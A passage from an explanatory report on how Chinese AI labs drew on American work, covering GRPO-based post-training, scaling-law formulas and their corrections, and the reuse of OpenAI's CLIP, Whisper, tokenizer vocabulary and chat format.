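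The rest of GRPO comes from PPO. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek kept the clipped steps and the penalty for drifting, but moved the penalty from the reward to the training objective. The critic it dropped is typically as large as the model being trained, so the saving is considerable, but the model has to write more answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than they use with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

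### Rewards from checkable answers

GRPO does not require human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and assign the reward, so training needs no raters or reward model, and a false answer scores zero however long or confident it is. This approach also made reasoning models practical to train, most famously DeepSeek-R1.

Americans borrowed GRPO in turn. Meta's SWE-RL used it to train a model to fix software bugs, with a simple rule that compared each proposed fix with the one programmers had made. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41% of the problems on a standard, human-checked test, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

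Checkable rewards do little to show whether an answer is polite, clear or safe, so developers combine them with learned preferences. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such combination. After supervised fine-tuning on more than a million examples, the team used DPO for mathematics, code and other tasks with definite answers. They had the model answer new questions, then ran the code or checked the results. They used answers that passed as the preferred examples and answers that failed as the rejected ones, making about 150,000 pairs. Stanford had designed DPO for human preferences, but these pairs came largely from automatic checks, with people reviewing some of the data.

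Alibaba then used GRPO, with eight answers per question, to improve qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on both human and automated judgements scored the answers. The team prioritised questions whose scores varied most, because the model could learn the most from them.

### What is left of the 2022 recipe

The order of the stages has changed much less than the methods used in them.

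| | InstructGPT (2022) | Qwen and Baichuan 2 (2023) | Qwen2.5 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts | Yes; over 100,000 examples at Baichuan | Over 1 million examples |
| Source of preferences | People | People | People, other models and automatic checks |
| Reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the last stage |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO, with some DPO at Baichuan | DPO, then GRPO |
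| Critic | Yes | Yes | No |

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, with GRPO, using rules to score reasoning tasks and a language model to grade open-ended answers against written criteria. ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model in DAPO, their 2025 variant of GRPO, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length.

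Chinese models of 2026 most likely keep the outline of InstructGPT, in which a developer fine-tunes a base model on good examples and then improves it by reinforcement learning on scored answers. Many also use GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped steps. Developers have largely dropped the critic, and people now supply a much smaller share of the scores. The smaller human role moves the method away from its original purpose. Christiano and colleagues wanted human judgement for tasks where nobody could write down a scoring rule, but recent progress has been fastest in mathematics and code, where developers can write one.

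## How did Chinese labs use OpenAI's and DeepMind's scaling laws?

Chinese labs took the scaling-law method largely from OpenAI and DeepMind, but they usually did their own measurements to set the numbers in the formulas. A lab can use these formulas to predict, from small models, how well a large one will do before paying to train it. Baidu, a Chinese company, produced an early large study of scaling laws, though it did the work at its lab in California.

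### Baidu's power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of the same data. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha\,m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data and $\beta$ is a negative number. Under a power law, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. For models that predict the next word, $\beta$ was about −0.066, so each doubling cut the error by about 4.4%. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

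Better network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster with more data. Two quite different designs had almost exactly the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a lab could compare designs on small data sets and expect the gains to carry over to large ones.

Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, and OpenAI extended the scaling research to Transformers. Heewoo Jun co-wrote the Baidu paper and one of OpenAI's, and Dario Amodei, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, guided OpenAI's first study.

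### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. At a loss of 2, the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. When nothing else was holding the model back, the loss depended on the number of parameters $N$ or the number of training tokens $D$:

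$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

$N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. Doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text cuts it by about 6%.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave the usual estimate of the computing needed for training, $C\approx 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many operations. With a fixed amount of computing, a lab can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. They found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the computing, a lab should make its model more than five times larger but use less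 than twice as much text.

Labs followed this advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

OpenAI's second paper added a floor to the formula. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted

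$$L(x)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

to models of images, video and mathematics, where $x$ can be size or computing. The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the data's own unpredictability. Even a perfect model can't always know which word an author will choose next. For language, Henighan and colleagues couldn't yet estimate the floor, because even the largest models were too far above it.

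### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find how a lab should split its computing budget between model size and training text. In one of their three methods, they set nine budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The best size for a given budget lies between models too small to have enough capacity and models so large that the budget runs out before they have been trained on enough text.

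As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of training text grew at nearly the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, a split known as compute-optimal.

Another of the methods fitted a single formula to all the runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. With a fixed compute budget $C$, $D=C/6N$, so a larger model shrinks the second term and raises the third. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. The best model size therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which is the square root of $C$ if $\alpha=\beta$.

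Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction at Gopher's scale. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and scored 67.6 on MMLU, the English-language exam benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0.

### Why the two labs disagreed

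Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning rate schedule, which was the same in every run, however short. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing OpenAI's set-up, changing it step by step, and measuring the exponent $a$ in $N\propto C^{a}$ each time.

| Set-up | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, reproduced | 0.84 |
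| Also counting the computing in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

DeepMind's explanation made little difference, and the other three changes accounted for most of the gap. The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. These models needed extra text to get past it, which made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with the budget.

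*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, which make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but hardly any of a large one. When Pearce and Song applied OpenAI's counting method and small model sizes to DeepMind's formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

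DeepMind had also published mistaken constants for its formula. At Chinchilla's scale, they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. The new constants are $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$ and $B=2085.43$, with exponents $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$.

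This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up since then. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model sizes DeepMind listed differ by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives, but that correcting them barely changed the ratio.

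According to Epoch AI's version of the formula, a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the training compute. A Chinese lab planning its first large model in 2023 could avoid this waste by reading DeepMind's paper.

### Baichuan forecasts its own loss

Baichuan made the most direct use of OpenAI's formula. Before training Baichuan 2, Yang and colleagues trained a series of small models, with 10 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to a trillion tokens each. They fitted Henighan's formula to the results in the form

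$$L_C=a\,C^{b}+L_\infty$$

and used it to predict the final losses of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 2.6 trillion tokens. They reported that the predictions were very accurate but gave no figure for the error. Their chart shows both models close to the curve.

By the rule of six operations, the largest trial took about 1.8 × 10²² operations and the 13-billion-parameter model about 2.0 × 10²³, so the forecast covered only an 11-fold increase. OpenAI had published a forecast covering a much larger increase six months earlier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used the same formula to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Baichuan probably had this example in mind, because both reports say that "the fitted scaling law" predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

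A forecast like this helps a lab decide whether a run is worth its cost and gives engineers a target. If the finished model's loss is well above the prediction, something has probably gone wrong. But the formula doesn't distinguish between computing spent on a larger model and computing spent on more text, so Baichuan couldn't use it to decide how to divide its budget. Baichuan trained its 13-billion-parameter model on 200 tokens per parameter, ten times DeepMind's ratio.

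### Why 01.AI chose a smaller model

01.AI knew DeepMind's rule and deliberately departed from it. *Yi* puts the compute-optimal amount of text for the 34-billion-parameter model, the one at the centre of the dispute over Llama, at around a trillion tokens. The company used 3.1 trillion. The training cost was about

$$6\times(34\times10^{9})\times(3.1\times10^{12})\approx 6.3\times10^{23}\text{ operations}$$

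which is close to Chinchilla's 5.8 × 10²³. If a lab spends the same budget at 20 tokens per parameter, then $D=20N$ and $C=120N^2$, so

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{6.3\times10^{23}}{120}}\approx 73\text{ billion}$$

and the training text comes to about 1.45 trillion tokens. The table compares this hypothetical model with Yi-34B. The predicted losses come from Epoch AI's version of the formula.

| | Yi-34B | Compute-optimal model |
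|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 73 billion |
| Training tokens | 3.1 trillion | 1.45 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.978 | 1.972 |
| Memory for the weights at 4 bits each | 17 GB | 36 GB |
| Operations to process one token in use | 68 billion | 145 billion |

The formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so the gap between the two losses means more than the losses themselves. That gap is tiny, equivalent to the smaller model choosing among about 0.6% more options at each token, but the smaller model needs less than half the memory and computing to run.

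01.AI said it chose 34 billion parameters so that the model could run on a consumer graphics card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. At four bits per parameter, Yi-34B fits with some room to spare, while the 73-billion-parameter model would need a second card or a more expensive one.

The saving in compute takes longer to appear. By the same formula, a compute-optimal model of about 65 billion parameters could have matched Yi's predicted loss with a fifth less training compute. That larger model would also need more compute to run, so Yi makes up for its extra training after users have processed about two trillion tokens. Because 01.AI paid for the training and released the weights, much of the saving went to other people who ran the model.

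Meta had made a similar choice with LLaMA. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 for each parameter of the largest dense Qwen3 model.

### MiniCPM measures the ratio again

A team at Tsinghua University and the Beijing start-up ModelBest ran its own experiments to find the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 192 tokens per parameter, almost ten times DeepMind's figure.

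Hu and colleagues reduced the training needed to fit a scaling law by changing the learning-rate schedule. Labs usually lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so a lab that wants to know how a model does after 10, 20 and 30 billion tokens has to train it three times. Hu and colleagues kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only in roughly the last tenth. They could then save copies of the model during a single run and finish each one with a short phase in which the rate fell. They did this for six model sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and fitted DeepMind's formula to the losses.

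They suggested that their ratio was higher than DeepMind's because DeepMind had used an older training set-up, and newer methods let a small model absorb more text. As a check, they estimated the ratio from Meta's published training curves for Llama 2. Their figures imply a ratio of roughly 70 to 100, between DeepMind's and their own.

The exact figure of 192 is doubtful. It is extrapolated from runs with at most 60 tokens per parameter, less than a third as many. Such fits are also easy to get wrong, as DeepMind's own mistake shows. The team may have left embeddings out of its model sizes, as OpenAI had, since it reports the sizes of its finished models that way. With a vocabulary of more than 70,000 tokens, this would substantially understate the size of the smallest models and raise the apparent ratio. Still, the Llama 2 estimate is some evidence that the best ratio had risen above 20.

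The team also used OpenAI's procedure for choosing the batch size, the amount of text a model reads before each adjustment to its weights. The best batch size grows as the loss, $L$, falls. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had estimated it at $2\times10^{8}/L^{4.76}$ tokens, and Hu and colleagues got $1.21\times10^{9}/L^{6.24}$. At a loss of 2.5, OpenAI's formula gives about 2.6 million tokens and Hu and colleagues' gives 4.0 million. MiniCPM trained with 3.9 million. For the learning rate, the team used a method developed mainly at Microsoft that keeps the best rate nearly constant as models grow.

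### Chinese labs publish their own laws

DeepSeek published scaling laws with its first general language model, in January 2024. Like DeepMind, it found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate. But it also found that the best ratio between them depends on the quality of the text, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. Better text favors a larger model and fewer tokens per parameter. A lab that cleans its data differently from DeepMind therefore has good reason to measure the ratio again.

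DeepSeek also fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size, whereas DeepMind had set both using rules of thumb. Porian and colleagues, who work in Israel, the United States and Germany, followed DeepSeek's approach to tune their own models, and their results roughly agreed with DeepSeek's formulas.

StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai, studied the same settings on a much larger scale in a 2025 project called Predictable Scale. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reports that StepFun used nearly a million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, and gives its formula for the best batch size $M$ alongside one worked out from DeepSeek's laws:

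$$M_{\text{StepFun}}=0.58\,D^{0.571}\qquad M_{\text{DeepSeek}}=0.086\,D^{0.688}$$

For a trillion training tokens, StepFun's formula gives a batch of about 4 million tokens and DeepSeek's about 15 million. The two companies used different data and training set-ups, and at this scale small differences in an exponent produce large differences in batch size. Such fits are also sensitive to which runs are included. When Schaipp, a researcher at France's Inria, refitted StepFun's kind of formula without the longest runs, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Schaipp then used StepFun's runs to develop a formula that treats batch size and the number of training steps separately, and recovered nearly the same law from 28% of the runs.

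The original scaling laws did not cover mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 400 tokens per parameter in use, or 22 per parameter in total. DeepMind fitted its formula to dense models, so the formula does not specify which parameter count to use. Moonshot ran its own experiments for Kimi K2 and found that, with the same amount of computing, a larger pool of experts gave a lower loss. It gave the model 384 experts, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 256, and still used eight for each token.

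### What the American papers saved

The papers mainly saved Chinese labs the work of inventing a way to plan training runs. Baichuan took a formula from OpenAI, and the MiniCPM team took one from DeepMind and a procedure from OpenAI. Both then trained their own small models to find the constants. 01.AI used DeepMind's ratio of training data to model size only to measure how far it was exceeding that ratio.

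DeepMind found that models like GPT-3 were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on, a result that was valuable even to labs that never used its exact figures. GLM-130B, from 2022, was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter. A year later, Baichuan and 01.AI were both using more than 90. DeepMind shares the credit for this change with Meta, whose LLaMA had shown the benefit of longer training.

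Finding the constants still took a lot of computing. Baichuan's largest trial model alone used up to 9% as much as its 13-billion-parameter model, and a lab with 1,000 chips would need about six weeks to repeat StepFun's experiments. StepFun has now published its results, so other labs can start from Chinese constants as well as American ones. Its disagreement with DeepSeek suggests that labs should still check the constants on their own data.

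## Which OpenAI releases went into Chinese vision, speech and text models?

Chinese developers reused OpenAI's weights most directly in models that process images or sound. Alibaba built an image-matching model on the weights of OpenAI's CLIP in 2022 and two audio models on those of OpenAI's Whisper in 2023 and 2024, but its newer models start from Google's weights or its own. Chinese labs mainly took a vocabulary and a conversation format from OpenAI's text releases.

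### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for a photo and its caption more similar. OpenAI's best CLIP image encoders were Vision Transformers, a Google design that cuts an image into small squares and treats each one as a token.

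*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, describes the procedure. At each step the model encodes a batch of images and their captions, then measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The probability it gives to caption $j$ for image $i$ is

$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

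where $\tau$ is a number that the model also learns. Suppose a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption, 0.2 to a caption about a wolf and 0.1 to one about a teapot. With $\tau$ at 0.07, OpenAI's starting value, the correct caption gets a probability of 77% and the loss is 0.26. Training then raises the first similarity and lowers the other two. The model also does the reverse, picking the right image for each caption, and the final loss averages the two directions.

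OpenAI used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each step compared more than a billion combinations. It had first tried training a model to write each caption word by word, but this was very inefficient. A simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise objects three times as fast. Switching from prediction to matching made learning another four times faster. DeepMind researchers had already popularised a version of the matching objective in 2018, and others had applied it to medical images and their descriptions.

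OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it gathered from the internet using 500,000 search terms. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each category and picks the one CLIP scores as the closest match. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP got 76.2% right without training on any of its labelled photos. The best earlier result of this kind was 11.5%. OpenAI released the weights under the permissive MIT licence but did not release the training data.

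### What Alibaba took for Chinese CLIP

CLIP's text encoder was trained on English, and machine-translating Chinese searches into English worked poorly on pictures from Chinese shopping sites. *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan et al., 2022) therefore kept OpenAI's image encoder but replaced the text encoder with one from the Harbin group that had earlier adapted Google's Chinese BERT.

Four of the five Chinese CLIP models, released by a team mostly at Alibaba, started from OpenAI's CLIP image weights. The largest started from a reproduction of CLIP, because OpenAI had never released a model of that size. The team first froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder to match it, then trained both together so that the image encoder could adapt to pictures from Chinese websites. They used about 200 million image-text pairs, largely from public collections.

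Reusing the weights saved relatively little computing. Training Chinese CLIP's version of OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer took 19.5 days on 128 NVIDIA V100 chips, or about 2,500 chip-days. OpenAI used about 3,100 chip-days on the same kind of chip to train the original. The weights probably helped more by making up for limited data. Yang and colleagues expected the limits of their Chinese data to hurt a model trained from scratch, and the two-stage method did better than that approach in their tests. Their model put the right match first in 56% of searches on a shopping test, compared with 43% for a Huawei model of the same size.

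### OpenCLIP, the public reproduction

The reproduction that Alibaba used for its largest model came from LAION, a German non-profit. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION and its partners, including the University of Washington and a German supercomputing centre, trained CLIP models on public data. They used the same Vision Transformer designs as OpenAI and nearly the same recipe, but started from random weights. Their version of OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer scored 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for the original, and scored ten points higher at finding the right photo for a caption.

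OpenAI's weights helped to choose the training data for OpenCLIP, as these models and their software are known, though OpenCLIP contains none of those weights. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION started with about 50 billion images and their accompanying text from the web. LAION used one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models to score how closely each English text matched its image, and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.28. It used a multilingual version of CLIP for other languages, with a slightly lower cut-off. The two filters removed about 90% of the collection.

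*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) concludes that this filtering ties OpenCLIP closely to OpenAI's model. The influence is weaker than in distillation, because OpenAI's model only selected existing training examples. A Chinese model that starts from OpenCLIP therefore reuses LAION's weights and OpenAI's method, with some indirect influence from OpenAI's weights.

### How to attach an image encoder to a language model

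CLIP can compare a picture with a caption, but it can't answer a question about the picture. For that, a developer has to connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed a simple way to do this. Its model, LLaVA, joined OpenAI's CLIP to Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama. Liu and colleagues worked at two American universities and Microsoft.

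For an image 224 pixels wide and high, CLIP's large Vision Transformer produces 256 vectors, one for each square of 14 by 14 pixels. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, while a typical 7-billion-parameter language model expects 4,096 per token. LLaVA bridges the gap with a learned matrix $W$:

$$H_v=W Z_v$$

$Z_v$ holds the image vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. For these sizes, $W$ contains about 4.2 million numbers, far fewer than either network has. The language model receives the converted vectors alongside the question and writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

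Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. OpenAI's text models had generated these examples from captions and lists of objects, without access to the images. CLIP stayed frozen in both stages. The training ran on eight chips, so a small team could copy the method.

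Alibaba's first Qwen-VL, released a few months later, was a more elaborate model of the same type. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023, *Qwen-VL*) started its image encoder from OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG rather than an OpenAI model. They probably chose it for its size. ViT-bigG has 1.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer image encoder has about 300 million. The encoder made up a fifth of Qwen-VL's parameters, and the language model, Qwen-7B, was Alibaba's own.

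Qwen-VL processes larger images, 448 pixels on each side, which produce 1,024 vectors. To shorten the language model's input, Alibaba added an attention layer with 256 learned queries. Each query collects information from all the image vectors, so the language model receives 256 vectors.

Alibaba also changed the encoder's weights considerably, training the encoder and the new layer on about 1.5 billion image-text samples while keeping the language model frozen. Nearly half of the distinct pairs came from LAION's collections, so OpenAI's filter influenced this stage too. The finished Qwen-VL answered 63.8% of questions about text in photographs correctly, compared with 50.7% for InstructBLIP, an earlier open model.

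01.AI followed LLaVA more closely in Yi-VL, replacing the single matrix with a small two-layer network. Its report, *Yi*, lists the encoder as "CLIP ViT-H/14". OpenAI created CLIP but never released a model of this size, so the weights almost certainly came from LAION. Training the larger Yi-VL took about ten days on 128 NVIDIA A100 chips. It scored 41.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. This was the best result for an open model at the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7%.

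### How Whisper's encoder got into Qwen-Audio

Chinese audio models built more directly on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts on the internet, including about 117,000 hours in languages other than English (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). OpenAI released the weights and the code for running the model.

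Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second pieces. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands, which gives 3,000 lists of 80 numbers for each piece. Two small layers combine neighbouring lists and halve their number to 1,500. A stack of Transformer layers, 32 in the largest model, then processes each list using information from the whole 30 seconds. The encoder outputs one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a separate decoder produces the transcript from these vectors.

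An audio chatbot already has a language model to write its answers, so it needs only Whisper's encoder. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) took the encoder weights (about 640 million parameters) from Whisper large-v2 and connected them to Qwen-7B. It merged the encoder's neighbouring output vectors in pairs, so 30 seconds of sound became 750 vectors. OpenAI had trained Whisper only on speech, but the encoder's output also carries information about background noise. This was useful to Alibaba, which wanted its model to handle music and everyday sounds as well.

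For Qwen-Audio, Alibaba also borrowed Whisper's way of specifying a task. Whisper's decoder begins with markers that set the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to include timestamps. Alibaba added markers for describing sounds and answering questions, and trained Qwen-Audio to timestamp each word, whereas Whisper timestamps only whole sentences.

A year later Alibaba dropped most of this system but kept using Whisper's weights. Qwen2-Audio replaced the markers with ordinary written instructions and started its encoder from the newer Whisper large-v3 (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*). On a Chinese transcription test that neither model had trained on, Qwen2-Audio's error rate was 7.5% and Whisper's was 7.7%. The small gap suggests that Alibaba's main contribution was adding abilities beyond transcription, such as answering spoken questions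 and identifying sounds.

Other Chinese labs used Whisper too. Zhipu's GLM-4-Voice (2024) and Moonshot's Kimi-Audio (2025) both built on the encoder from large-v3.

### GPT-2, a vocabulary and a chat format

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019 and didn't release another language model's weights for six years. GPT-2's vocabulary was designed for English, which made the weights a poor starting point for Chinese. Early Chinese projects, such as CPM, generally used GPT-2's design but trained their own weights. GPT2-Chinese, which the programmer Zeyao Du posted on GitHub in 2019, combined GPT-2's architecture with the tokenizer from Google's BERT.

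Alibaba took its vocabulary from later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI published their vocabulary, a list of about 100,000 pieces of text called cl100k, along with tiktoken, a fast program for splitting text into those pieces. The list was built with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to form "the".

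Bai and colleagues at Alibaba built the first Qwen's tokenizer from OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary. They added common Chinese characters and words, and words from other languages, to reach about 152,000 entries, so up to two thirds of the vocabulary came from OpenAI. They also split numbers into single digits, as Llama does. In their tests, Qwen's tokenizer encoded text in fewer tokens than Llama's or Baichuan's in most languages. Zhipu took a similar approach for GLM-4 in 2024, merging its own Chinese and multilingual entries with cl100k for a total of about 150,000.

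A vocabulary is far less valuable than weights because it lists common strings of characters but not what they mean, and Alibaba still had to train a vector for every entry. Starting from cl100k gave Alibaba good coverage of English and computer code without much work.

Qwen and Yi also adopted OpenAI's ChatML format, or something close to it. ChatML marks the start and end of each message and labels it with a role (system, user or assistant), so that a model receiving the whole conversation as one long text can tell the speakers apart. Their developers calculated the training loss only on the assistant's messages, so that the models learned to answer users rather than imitate them. 01.AI reported that the format substantially affected Yi's performance, though another consistent set of markers would probably have worked as well.

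### What replaced CLIP and Whisper

Alibaba has changed the starting point of its encoders several times.

| Model | Year | Encodes | Source of the encoder's starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 2023 | Images | LAION's OpenCLIP |
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | Images | Apple's DFN, another CLIP-style model |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | Images | None; trained from scratch |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | Images | Google's SigLIP 2 |
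| Qwen-Audio | 2023 | Sound | OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2024 | Sound | OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | Sound | None; trained from scratch |

Alibaba trained its own vision encoder, then went back to American weights. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read text in images, lists SigLIP 2 as Qwen3-VL's encoder. It also reports that Moonshot made Kimi-VL's encoder by further training the first SigLIP. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, uses a version of the same encoder.

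SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the loss. For each image, CLIP's loss scores every caption relative to the others in the batch, while SigLIP's classifies each image-caption pair independently as a match or a mismatch. Chinese labs that use SigLIP therefore build on Google's weights and a modified form of OpenAI's method. The first SigLIP, from March 2023, predates Google DeepMind and counts as Google's work, while SigLIP 2 counts as the work of both Google and Google DeepMind.

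Some Chinese labs used CLIP's training method but trained all the weights themselves. In 2023, Shanghai AI Laboratory trained InternViT, an image encoder with 6 billion parameters, from random weights using CLIP's loss. Alibaba's encoder for Qwen2.5-VL also began with CLIP-style training.

DeepSeek-OCR, a document reader from October 2025, also used OpenAI's CLIP weights, combining CLIP's large encoder with one from Meta. In the next version, from January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the CLIP encoder with a small Qwen language model.

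Alibaba replaced OpenAI's audio weights with its own encoder. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), it trained the encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, about 29 times as much as OpenAI used for the original Whisper. Four fifths of that audio was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts. OpenAI had tried to remove such transcripts from its first training set, though it later used them heavily for large-v3. Alibaba's encoder has about 600 million parameters, nearly the same as Whisper's, but produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio, half as many as Qwen2-Audio.

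*Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes Alibaba's encoder as "Whisper-like", with changes to the first layers and to how much of the audio each moment can draw on. Because training such an encoder from scratch takes enormous computing power, the paper improves Whisper's existing weights instead, using a similar mixture of data. *UniWhisper* (2026) also starts from Whisper large-v3 and connects it to Alibaba's small Qwen3 language model. Whisper's weights are still a common starting point for researchers who can't train on 20 million hours of data, even though Alibaba no longer needs them.

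OpenAI's contributions lasted longer in text models. Qwen3, from 2025, kept the vocabulary of about 152,000 entries and ChatML's markers, and Kimi K2 uses similar markers. Alibaba expanded the vocabulary to about 250,000 entries for Qwen3.5 in 2026. OpenAI's and Alibaba's vocabularies are both public, so anyone can count how many of OpenAI's entries remain.

### Has anyone in China built on gpt-oss?

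In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache licence. The two models have about 21 and 117 billion parameters. Such a release would have greatly helped Chinese labs six years earlier, but by 2025 they had strong open models of their own, some several times larger.

The leading Chinese labs report pretraining their own base models, so their 2026 models are unlikely to have started from gpt-oss. Gpt-oss is also awkward to pretrain further, because OpenAI released only the finished reasoning models and not their base models. Smaller Chinese developers may well have fine-tuned gpt-oss or trained on its answers. The licence permits both, and training on its answers would be hard for outsiders to detect.

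## Which American software do Chinese labs train and serve models with?

Chinese labs train and serve their models mostly with the same open-source tools as American labs. Universities, Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft made most of these tools, and the safety-motivated labs made very few. As of 2026, DeepSeek has replaced many of the tools with its own code, some of which American developers now use. Most Chinese labs still depend on PyTorch and on CUDA, the software for programming NVIDIA's chips.

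### Who made the tools

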